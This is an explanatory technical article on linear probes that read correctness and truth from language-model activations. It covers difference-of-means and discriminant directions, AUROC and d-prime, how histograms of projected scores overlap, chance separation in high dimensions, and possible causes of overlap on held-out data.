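# Linear probes for correctness in language models: reading projections and partial class separation

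## How a linear probe scores an activation

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of what the network is processing. In work on language models, the property is often correctness, meaning whether the model's answer to a question is right or whether a sentence in its input is true. The probe multiplies each number in one of the model's internal vectors by a weight and adds up the products to get a single score. Scores for right and wrong answers usually differ on average but still overlap a good deal.

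That pattern has two possible explanations. The model may have one internal variable that varies with correctness, which the probe has detected. Or the probe may have added together many cues, each only slightly related to correctness, into a sum that no part of the model computes. Both cases produce a list of weights and two overlapping distributions, so it helps to know exactly what the score is before interpreting it.

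### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer makes two contributions at every token position. An attention step brings in information from that position and the ones before it, and a feed-forward step processes the position by itself. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) the update takes this form, where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ:

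h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that the name comes from each layer adding to its input instead of replacing it. After twenty layers, the vector is the starting vector plus everything those layers have added. In a proposition, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes that the residual stream is therefore the only channel through which components of a standard transformer pass information across layers and positions. Any information about correctness that later layers could use has to travel through it, so researchers mostly probe there.

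An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used two models that each had 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. In either model, a twelve-token sentence produces 384 activations to choose from when fitting a probe. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an activation cannot reflect the whole sentence until the last token. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took their activations at the closing full stop. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences among activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

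### Four labels that are easy to confuse

The labels in the training data determine what a probe can learn, and work on "truth" and "correctness" uses at least four kinds.

| Label | Question behind it | Usual place to take the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Statement truth | Is this sentence true, whoever wrote it? | End of the sentence |
| Correctness of a finished answer | Does the answer the model has just written match the reference? | Tokens of the answer |
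| Correctness predicted in advance | Will the model's answer match the reference? | Last token of the question |
| Honesty | Does the output agree with what the model represents as true? | Tokens of the response |

The statement "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false regardless of which model reads it. Marks and Tegmark used only statements of this kind and excluded text such as "What country is Paris in? France", which they treat as having no truth value. Correctness, by contrast, depends on both the question and the model, since one model may answer correctly where another fails. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) generally counts a finished answer as correct if the reference answer appears in it before any wrong alternative, and takes activations from the tokens of the exact answer and their immediate neighbours.

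In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activation earlier, at the last token of the question. They then let the model answer, graded the answer, and used the grade as the activation's label. A probe trained on these labels cannot be assessing the answer, because the model has not produced one when the activation is recorded. It can pick up how hard the question is, how familiar the person or city in it is, or something like confidence.

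Honesty concerns whether a speaker's assertions match their beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes it from truthfulness with the example of a referee who could not have known what happened, and whose honest call could therefore be wrong. A model can also produce a false sentence without being mistaken, as when it follows an instruction to answer incorrectly and writes that Paris is in Egypt. Even without such an instruction, a model's output can fail to reflect what it knows. In *Inside-Out* (2025), an average of 7.2 per cent of questions had a correct answer that never appeared in 1,000 sampled attempts, although the model's internal scores met the study's test for full knowledge.

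If every training example comes from a context in which the model answers truthfully, the correct answer always matches the model's output, and fitting the probe cannot determine which of the two the direction follows. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines this problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates truth from what the user expects by telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement goes against the user's expectation. A probe's published name is a poor guide to its labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying and deception. They differ mainly in their training data, and some that are called deception probes are in effect lie detectors.

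### Three ways to find a direction

Suppose a researcher has activations with labels. Write μ₊ for the average activation of the positive class (right answers, say) and μ₋ for the average of the negative class. The simplest direction is the difference of means:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Linear discriminant analysis, which R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936, corrects that difference for the way activations scatter inside each class:

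w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. It measures how much each coordinate varies among cases with the same label, and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on combinations of coordinates that vary a lot within a class and increases the weight on those that vary little.

Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where w·h is the dot product of weights and activation and b is a constant. Instead of starting from the averages, it fits w and b by minimising the total of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training cases, where y is 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones. Cases where the probe gives the wrong class a high probability add the most to this total.

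The first two formulas can give different directions, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose activations for right answers average (1, 0) and those for wrong answers average (−1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the first axis. The within-class covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and its inverse has rows (2.78, −2.22) and (−2.22, 2.78). Multiplying the inverse by (2, 0) gives (5.56, −4.44), which points about 39 degrees away from the difference of means.

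The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it is useless by itself. The discriminant still gives it a large negative weight, because it shares most of its noise with the first coordinate and subtracting it cancels some of that noise. A large weight is therefore not evidence that a coordinate is itself related to correctness. Take a wrong answer at (0.5, 1.5), where noise has raised both coordinates by 1.5. Its difference-of-means score is 0.5, which misclassifies it as right. Its discriminant score, with the direction scaled to length one, is 0.781 × 0.5 − 0.625 × 1.5, or about −0.55, which correctly classifies it as wrong. With Gaussian noise and a cut-off at zero, the difference of means misclassifies about 16 per cent of cases and the discriminant about 5 per cent.

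The discriminant direction outperforms the difference of means only while the noise has the same pattern. In a second dataset with the same averages but a correlation of −0.8, the old discriminant direction would misclassify 28 per cent of cases, while the difference of means would still misclassify 16 per cent. Marks and Tegmark apply the covariance correction only when the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases.

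They also prove that logistic regression finds the discriminant direction when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and data are unlimited. When a boundary can separate the training cases perfectly, logistic regression tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. Marks and Tegmark regard both tendencies as drawbacks for someone who wants the direction along which a model represents truth. If an unrelated feature lies at an oblique angle to the truth direction, a good classifier's direction tilts away from that feature and no longer matches the truth direction.

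Yao, Li and Liu (2026) draw the distinction more sharply in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A mean difference is a displacement between two points in activation space, whereas a probe's weights define a function that maps each point to a score. Multiplying the first coordinate of every activation by ten also multiplies the first entry of the mean difference by ten, but the first weight must be divided by ten to keep the scores the same. Both are stored as lists of 4,096 numbers and usually compared by angle, but this comparison assumes a fixed definition of length and angle that need not apply to the model. In the example, one signal with correlated noise produces the 39-degree angle, so a wide angle between two probes is not by itself evidence of two signals.

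### From a score to a decision

With a direction in hand, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues score an activation h by its centred projection:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where μ = ½(μ₊ + μ₋)

Dividing by ‖w‖ scales the direction to unit length, and subtracting μ puts zero midway between the two class averages. To classify cases, someone picks a threshold and labels every case that scores above it correct.

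The obvious threshold, which is zero for this score and 0.5 for a probability, can be a bad one. Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 sentences that one of their models had written, just under half of them true. The classifier marked about 70 per cent as true, and the version for layer 28 reached 64 per cent accuracy with a threshold of 0.5. They then used 30 per cent of the sentences to choose a new threshold, which averaged 0.88. Accuracy on the rest was 71 per cent, with the same activations and the same kind of classifier.

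Researchers therefore often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose three right answers score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and three wrong answers score 1.1, −0.4 and −1.3. The right answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible right-wrong pairs, all except 0.9 against 1.1 and 0.2 against 1.1, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A threshold of 0 classifies five of the six answers correctly and a threshold of 1 only three, but the AUROC is the same for both.

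An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, with each tied pair counted as half correct. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect it. When both classes' scores are Gaussian with the same standard deviation, AUROC also determines d-prime, the gap between the class means in standard deviations.

### Held-out data and the choice of layer

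A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 activations, even if their labels are random. Accuracy on the training cases therefore means little. Azaria and Mitchell checked for this by shuffling their labels. Average training accuracy fell from 86.4 to 62.5 per cent, so their classifier could not just memorise the data, though it still beat chance on the shuffled labels.

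The standard safeguard is to test a probe on examples that were not used to fit it. How much the test shows depends on what the researchers held out. When Marks and Tegmark tested a probe on its own dataset, they held out a random fifth of the statements, all built from the same template as the rest. Azaria and Mitchell held out whole topics, training on five (cities, inventions and so on) and testing on the sixth. A probe that had learned only topic-specific patterns would fail this test.

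Choosing a layer can also cause overfitting, because if someone tries thirty layers and reports the best test result, that result is partly luck. *LUMOS* (2026) follows the usual remedy and keeps the layer with the highest AUROC on separate development data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions just for choosing the layer. They sampled every second layer in models under 10 billion parameters and every fourth in larger ones. For the main test, they split the remaining questions into five parts and used each part in turn as the test set, computing the direction from the other four. AUROC was low in early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network.

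The best layer to probe varies with the model and the data. Azaria and Mitchell got their highest average accuracy at layer 20 in OPT-6.7b and at layer 16 in LLaMA2-7b. On sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, layer 28 gave the highest accuracy, and they had no explanation for the change.

### Early history

Current methods descend from the work described here, whose models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the technique on image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. In the image network ResNet-50, their probes' error fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block they measured. A layer cannot add information about the image, so the fall meant that later layers put the information into a form that a weighted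 sum could use. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied the idea to truth without using labels. They completed each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", giving probabilities p₊ and p₋, and searched for a direction that minimised [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)². The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second rules out answering 0.5 to everything. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method reached 71.2 per cent accuracy, against 67.2 for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 for logistic regression with labels. The search does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so for scoring they used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

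In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on labelled statements from six topics and reached average accuracies of 71 and 83 per cent on their two models. The classifier is often cited alongside linear probes, but it had three hidden layers, so its success did not show that one direction was enough. Other researchers soon found that it failed on sentences containing "not", as did the probes of Burns and colleagues. Marks and Tegmark responded by testing deliberately simple statements and their negations. At one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated along one axis and their negations along another, roughly perpendicular axis; at later layers the two axes aligned. Training probes on both kinds of statement improved performance on other datasets, and adding the difference-of-means direction to activations usually changed the model's true-or-false judgments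 more than adding other probes' directions. They concluded that large enough models represent truth linearly, but acknowledged that their statements could not separate "true" from "commonly believed". In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues found that such probes' outputs often shift with irrelevant preceding text.

### The linear representation hypothesis

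The usual justification for reading a model with weighted sums is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularized this wording in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak version, which covers some. The strong version is false because some language models represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't represented as a direction doesn't show that no others are.

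A feature counts as linearly represented at a given layer of a model, on a given dataset, if some weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. Whether the model uses that representation to produce its output is a separate question, which only an intervention on the activations can test.

A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on exactly how the feature is defined. Linear probes on a model trained on the board game Othello reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99 per cent when they were "mine" and "yours". The survey also describes an unresolved mismatch between theory and experiment. The theorems that predict linear structure apply to the final layer, but most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

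*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) divides the hypothesis differently, into linear representation and linear accessibility. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates recovers that strength. A probe's accuracy is direct evidence only about linear accessibility.

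Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues go further, arguing that if one simple direction separates right from wrong answers across diverse datasets, correctness is probably "represented as a coherent feature direction". Success on new datasets is evidence against cues specific to the training set, but the probe could still be using several cues that occur together, such as the fame of the person in the question and the ordinariness of its wording. The survey's definition doesn't rule this out either. A probe that is right 80 per cent of the time passes at a tolerance of 0.2 and fails at 0.1, whether that accuracy comes from a single internal variable or from two hundred weak cues combined.

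## What a histogram of projections can show

Researchers who fit a correctness probe often plot separate histograms of its scores for right and wrong answers. If both histograms are bell-shaped, the distance between them determines the AUROC, the accuracy and whether the combined scores have two peaks. This reading also assumes that the plotted examples weren't used to fit the probe's direction. If they were, pure noise can produce a clean separation. But heavy overlap can come from a variable that closely tracks correctness.

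### Two normal curves of equal spread

Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with means m₊ and m₋, respectively, and the same standard deviation σ. Then d-prime (d′) is (m₊ − m₋)/σ. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution below x, so that Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

To get from d-prime to AUROC, draw one right answer with score X and one wrong answer with score Y. The difference X − Y is also normal, with mean m₊ − m₋. Because the variances of independent draws add up, its standard deviation is √2 σ. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

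AUROC = Φ((m₊ − m₋) / (√2 σ)) = Φ(d′/√2)

A threshold midway between the means lies d′/2 standard deviations from each of them, so it classifies a share Φ(d′/2) of either class correctly.

| AUROC | d-prime | Accuracy at the midpoint | Wrong answers that outscore the average right answer | Peaks when the classes are pooled in equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.7 | 64% | 24% | One |
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 72% | 12% | One |
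| 0.90 | 1.8 | 82% | 3.5% | One |
| 0.92 | 2.0 | 84% | 2.3% | One, with a flat top |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 88% | 1.0% | Two, with a 6% dip between them |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 still misclassifies more than one answer in four when the threshold is midway between the class means. AUROC also changes slowly near the top of its range. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 takes about one more standard deviation of separation, twice as much as raising it from 0.69 to 0.80.

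### One peak or two

Two classes often produce a histogram with only one peak. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only when d-prime exceeds 2, meaning that the means are more than two standard deviations apart. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) gives a short proof. A normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards everywhere else. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint between them, so their sum has a dip there. If the means are closer than that, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, and the sum has its only peak there.

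The combined distribution of heights among young American adults has a single peak, even though men are usually taller than women. In a national survey, men averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. Based on these figures, a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman about 90 per cent of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.90. A pooled histogram of probe scores could likewise have one peak, which would not be evidence that the probe performs poorly.

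Two peaks are even rarer when the classes are unequal in size. If 70 per cent of answers are right, the means must be at least 2.7 standard deviations apart to produce two peaks, based on factors tabulated by Schilling and colleagues. That separation corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.97. Even with equal classes, the means must be about three standard deviations apart for the curve to dip 36 per cent below its peaks.

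A histogram can also show two peaks when there is only one class. A 1914 photograph of 175 male students lined up by height appears to show two peaks. Small samples are a common cause. In 1964, a researcher drew twelve histograms of 50 random normal values each, and about eight were irregular enough to look two-peaked.

Real peaks may correspond to something other than the labels. Suppose half of a dataset asks about cities and half about birth years. The city questions score four standard deviations higher, but within each topic the score is unrelated to correctness. The pooled histogram has two obvious peaks, one for each topic. If the model is right equally often on both topics, the AUROC is 0.5. If it gets 80 per cent of the city questions and 40 per cent of the birth-year questions right, the AUROC is about 0.71, although the probe is useless within either topic.

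### Unequal spreads, long tails and hidden subgroups

The two classes can have different spreads. If right answers have standard deviation σ₊ and wrong answers σ₋, the same derivation gives AUROC = Φ((m₊ − m₋)/√(σ₊² + σ₋²)). *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives this formula with one class scaled to a standard deviation of 1. When the spreads differ, d-prime is ambiguous unless we specify which standard deviation goes in the denominator.

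Suppose the scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean −1.5 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. The AUROC is 0.75. Flagging every answer that scores below 0 catches 77 per cent of the wrong answers (the hit rate) and also flags 50 per cent of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). Psychologists commonly estimate d-prime from one such pair of rates, as Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The estimate here is 0.75, but moving the threshold to −1.5 raises it to 1.5 for the same scores.

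*Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) examines how much harm this does in memory research. It simulates thousands of experiments whose two conditions differ only in where people set their threshold. Analyses based on d-prime often found a difference in memory that was not there. The paper recommends d_a, which divides the gap between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. Using d_a kept false findings near 5 per cent in almost all the simulated scenarios. In the example, d_a is 0.95, and Φ(d_a/√2) gives the correct AUROC of 0.75.

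A researcher can check for unequal spreads by computing Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate) at several thresholds. If the spreads are equal, the value should stay about the same. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* applies this check to individual listeners.

Unequal spreads also affect the best decision rule, which can need two cut-offs on a single axis. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* (Das and Geisler, 2021) uses quadratic boundaries for such cases. In the example, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, scores below −1.2 or above 2.2 are more likely to belong to wrong answers. Anyone who assumes that a higher score always means a better answer would therefore misread the scores above 2.2.

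A long tail distorts d-prime far more than AUROC. If two normal classes are one standard deviation apart and 1 per cent of the right answers are moved out to a score of 50, the AUROC stays at 0.76, but the outliers inflate the standard deviation so much that converting d_a to an AUROC gives only 0.62. It is safer to compute AUROC directly from the ranking and use the conversion only when both histograms look roughly normal.

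Huang, Liu and Marron (2012) note in *Bidirectional discrimination with application to data visualization* that linear classifiers can do badly when classes contain distinct subpopulations. If right answers split evenly between clusters at −2 and +2 while wrong answers cluster at 0, the AUROC is 0.5, although the classes are easy to tell apart in a histogram.

The subgroup may also make a probe look better than it is. Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested sometimes replied "I don't know", and the researchers counted those replies as wrong. These replies scored near the negative extreme, below the wrong answers that the models had attempted. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's wrong answers are abstentions that score, on average, three standard deviations below the right answers, and the rest are attempts that average only 0.7 below. The overall AUROC is 0.78, but for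 attempted answers alone it is 0.69.

### Thresholds and base rates

AUROC does not depend on how common wrong answers are, but the usefulness of a warning does. Consider 10,000 answers of which 5 per cent are wrong, and a probe with a d-prime of 2. Someone sets the threshold so that it flags 5 per cent of the right answers. For normal scores of equal spread, *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* gives the hit rate as

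hit rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate) + d′) = Φ(−1.64 + 2) ≈ 0.64

The probe flags about 319 of the 500 wrong answers and 475 of the 9,500 right ones. Only about 40 per cent of the flagged answers are wrong, even though the AUROC is 0.92. If half of all the answers were wrong, 93 per cent of those flagged at the same threshold would be wrong.

A stricter threshold makes each flag more reliable but catches fewer errors. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, two thirds of the flagged answers are wrong, but the probe catches only 37 per cent of the errors. With a threshold strict enough that nine in ten flagged answers are wrong, it would catch just over 11 per cent.

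The midpoint threshold is a poor choice for such data. It classifies 84 per cent of the answers correctly, while marking every answer as right would score 95 per cent.

Published tests usually involve a more even mix of correct and incorrect answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose datasets on which their models had mid-range accuracy, because estimating the average of each class takes many examples of both. This is sensible for finding a direction, but a user whose model is wrong 5 per cent of the time cannot expect the flags to have the same precision as on those datasets, even if the two score distributions stay the same.

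### Ranking and calibration

A score ranks answers well if right answers tend to score above wrong ones. It is calibrated if its values can be read as probabilities, so that about 80 per cent of answers scored 0.8 are right. A classifier that gave every right answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50 would rank perfectly but be badly calibrated. A classifier that gave every answer the same score, equal to the model's overall accuracy, would be calibrated but would not rank the answers at all, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

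A raw projection can't be read as a probability, because it can be negative or far above 1. Its scale also depends on the size of the activations, which differs between layers and models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use their scores only for ranking and do not convert them to probabilities.

For two normal classes of equal spread, the conversion is simple. Let s be the score's distance from the midpoint in standard deviations, and let r be the share of all answers that are right. The log-odds that an answer is right are

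ln(r/(1 − r)) + d′ × s

The same projection can correspond to very different probabilities of being right, depending on the questions and the model. If d′ is 2 and an answer's projection is half a standard deviation above the midpoint, d′ × s is 1. That answer has a 73 per cent chance of being right if half of all answers are right, a 98 per cent chance if 95 per cent are right, and a 40 per cent chance if 20 per cent are right.

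Researchers can fit the slope and constant of this line to labelled answers kept out of training, then group new answers by predicted probability and check what share of each group is right. A fit made on easy questions may give wrong probabilities on hard ones even if the ranking still holds. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had this kind of problem, so it needed a much higher threshold on sentences written by a model.

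### Separation by chance

The calculations so far assume the direction was fixed before anyone looked at the scores. If a researcher plots the same examples used to fit the direction, samples from two identical populations can look completely separate.

In *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) drew two samples of 50 points each from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution. They trained a linear classifier to tell the samples apart and projected the points onto its direction. The two groups were very well separated, although there was no real difference between them.

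The size of the effect is easy to work out for the difference-of-means direction. Take n examples of pure noise, half with each label, with d independent coordinates of variance 1. Each class average has a variance of 2/n in every coordinate, so the difference between the averages has a variance of 4/n. Summed over all coordinates, the squared length of the difference is about 4d/n. Projecting the averages onto their own difference gives a gap equal to that length, while the scatter within each class stays close to 1. Hence

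d′ on the training examples ≈ √(4d/n)

With 4,096 coordinates and 400 examples, the d-prime on the training data is 6.4, which gives an AUROC indistinguishable from 1. On held-out data the expected d-prime is zero, because the new noise is independent of the direction. Adding training examples reduces the spurious separation slowly. Even with 48,540 examples, the largest training set Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used, noise of this kind would still give a training AUROC of about 0.66. Their published figures avoid this problem because they come from held-out questions.

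Held-out results also vary by chance. With 50 right and 50 wrong test answers, the AUROC of a useless direction varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a result of 0.58 would not be surprising.

Wei and colleagues propose a permutation test for cases with too little data to hold any out. The researcher shuffles the labels, fits a new direction to them, measures the gap, and repeats this many times. The real gap counts as evidence only if it is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. Each shuffle needs a newly fitted direction because fitting itself widens the gap, and shuffled gaps measured along the original direction would not include that effect. In their noise example, the original gap was not unusual compared with the shuffled ones.

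The result of a test also depends on the choice of statistic. In another example, the two samples came from a normal distribution and a heavier-tailed one with the same mean. A test using the gap between the sample means found no difference, but one that divided the gap by the spread did. Both were correct, because the distributions had the same mean but different shapes.

#### Counting the labelings that a boundary can produce

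Thomas Cover's counting theorem, from 1965, explains why fitted classifiers can separate noise. It gives the number of ways to split p points into two classes with a flat boundary through the origin in n dimensions. The points must be in general position, meaning that no n of them, or fewer, are linearly dependent. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds one point at a time. If some boundary that produces an existing labeling can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point in either class, so the labeling turns into two. Otherwise it stays one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labelings that double is the count for p points in n − 1 dimensions. Solving the recurrence gives

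C(n, p) = 2 × [sum over i from 0 to n − 1 of (p − 1 choose i)]

A probe with a constant term acts like a boundary through the origin in one extra dimension. For the four corners of a square, the dimension n is therefore 3, and a straight line can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings. The other two give each pair of diagonally opposite corners its own class.

By the formula, all 2^p labelings are separable when p is no larger than n, and exactly half are when p = 2n. When n is large, the separable fraction falls sharply near p = 2n. For a probe on 4,096 coordinates plus a constant, about 98 per cent of random labelings of 8,000 points are perfectly separable, compared with about 1 per cent for 8,400 points.

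Hall, Marron and Neeman found in *Geometric Representation of High Dimension Low Sample Size Data* (2003) that a small sample in very many dimensions tends to lie at the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle. A flat boundary can separate any set of those corners from the rest.

#### Data piling

In high dimensions, the training scores can take only two values, one for each class. Ahn and Marron (2010) study directions that produce such scores in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, explain that these directions exist once the number of dimensions is at least one less than the number of examples. The histogram then consists of two spikes, with zero within-class variance and infinite d-prime, regardless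 of what the labels mean.

Infinitely many directions produce such spikes. To find the one that puts the spikes furthest apart, multiply the difference of means by a generalised inverse of the covariance matrix of all the examples. When there are too few dimensions for perfect spikes, the same formula gives Fisher's discriminant direction. A researcher who applies a standard covariance correction to 400 activations of 4,096 numbers may therefore get perfect spikes without having found a real difference between the classes. New examples projected onto the same direction usually spread out again. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) treats piling of independent test data as a separate phenomenon, which appears only in the limit as the number of dimensions grows.

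#### When variance lies in few dimensions

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces separation by chance. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th principal direction. The argument for the difference of means still works if d is replaced by an effective dimension:

d_eff = (sum of λᵢ)² / (sum of λᵢ²)

If all the variances are equal, d_eff is the full number of coordinates. If d_eff is 50, 400 examples of noise give a training d-prime of about 0.7 instead of 6.4. This still corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69, which a reader could mistake for a modest real effect.

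Cover's count also falls if the points lie exactly in a lower-dimensional space. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that the theorem holds for points in a flat subspace, with the subspace's dimension in place of the full one. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the result to curved sets and to data made up of several pieces. Most labelings cannot be separated linearly once the number of points exceeds twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans.

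But even a little variance in the remaining directions restores the original count, because Cover's theorem concerns whether a boundary exists, however narrow the gap. Low effective dimension therefore protects the difference of means better than it protects a discriminant or a logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, since both can use directions in which the activations barely vary.

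### Why held-out scores overlap

Apart from sampling error, separation on held-out data can't be due to chance. The remaining overlap between the classes could have several causes, some of which would be present even if the model had a precise internal variable for correctness.

| Possible cause | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Noisy labels | Regrade by hand the answers that score far on the wrong side for their label |
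| Lucky guesses | Ask each question again in other words, and see whether the right answer comes back |
| Graded confidence | Sample 20 answers per question and plot the score against the share that are right |
| Mixed subgroups | Compute AUROC separately for each topic, answer format and type of error |
| A badly estimated direction | Plot held-out AUROC against the number of training examples |
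| Weak encoding | Compare other layers, other tokens and non-linear classifiers on held-out data |

Mislabelled examples limit the AUROC a probe can reach. If a random 10 per cent of the labels in a balanced dataset are wrong, a probe that separates the true classes perfectly will have an AUROC of only 0.90. In the histogram, the mislabelled cases in each class form a small bump under the main peak of the other class. Such errors do occur. One example printed by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues gives 1962 as the reference birth year for the painter Kazimir Malevich, who died in 1935. The error may be in the dataset or only in the printed table.

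Lucky guesses are especially common in multiple-choice tests, where a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used open-ended questions to avoid such guesses. They still found correct answers with very low scores, such as the birth year of the actor Jim Carter. It is impossible to tell from a single answer whether the model knew the year or guessed it.

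The scores of right and wrong answers can overlap heavily without any error by the probe if the model's confidence is graded. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and the score equals that chance exactly. Some questions with a 70 per cent chance will come out wrong, and some with a 30 per cent chance will come out right, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, rather than 1. Right-or-wrong labels also treat a birth year off by one year the same as one off by a century. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues often saw near misses among the wrong answers with the highest scores, and they acknowledge that labels from a single answer hide such gradations.

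A badly estimated direction can make strong information look weak. Let δ be the d-prime along the true difference of means, with independent noise of equal variance in d coordinates. Estimating the direction from n examples adds a random vector of squared length 4d/n to the true difference, so that

d′ on held-out data ≈ δ² / √(δ² + 4d/n)

When δ is 2, a probe trained on 400 examples with 4,096 coordinates each has a held-out d-prime of only 0.6. Its AUROC is 0.66, compared with a possible 0.92. With 48,540 examples, the AUROC would be 0.91.

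This cause can be largely ruled out for the trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. The probes worked well after training on as few as 160 questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the performance from the full training set. The researchers take this efficiency as support for a linear representation of correctness. It also shows that the noise in the activations is spread very unevenly. Under the formula, if the noise were spread evenly across 4,096 coordinates, a probe with a true d-prime of 1.2 would reach an AUROC of only about 0.54 after training on 160 examples. A low effective dimension may therefore explain the efficiency as much as a simple representation of correctness does.

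Weak encoding is the most plausible explanation for the overlap only when the other causes do not account for it. If a non-linear classifier does much better on held-out data, the activation contains the information in a form that a linear probe cannot use. If no classifier does better at any layer or token, the model's activations may contain no more information about correctness. For example, a model that learned a false birth year in training may be in much the same internal state when it recalls that year as when it recalls a true one, in which case no probe could separate the two.

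## Why one axis and many weak signals look alike

A single variable inside the model and many small cues can produce identical histograms of held-out scores. Distinguishing them requires measuring how separate readouts of correctness vary among answers with the same label, which the histograms don't show.

### The two hypotheses

Suppose the model computes a number *a* for each answer, and *a* tends to be higher when the answer is right. It could be something like confidence, which is sometimes high for a wrong answer. The coherent-axis hypothesis is that separate readouts of correctness, such as probes trained on different datasets, all depend on *a*. Each readout also has its own noise, which is unrelated to correctness and to the noise in the other readouts.

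The aggregate hypothesis is that the activation contains many cues whose averages differ slightly between right and wrong answers, and that only the probe combines them into a single number. One cue might reflect how famous the person in a question is, and another how ordinary the wording is. In the pure case, the cues are independent within each class, so among right answers, questions about famous people are no more likely than others to have ordinary wording.

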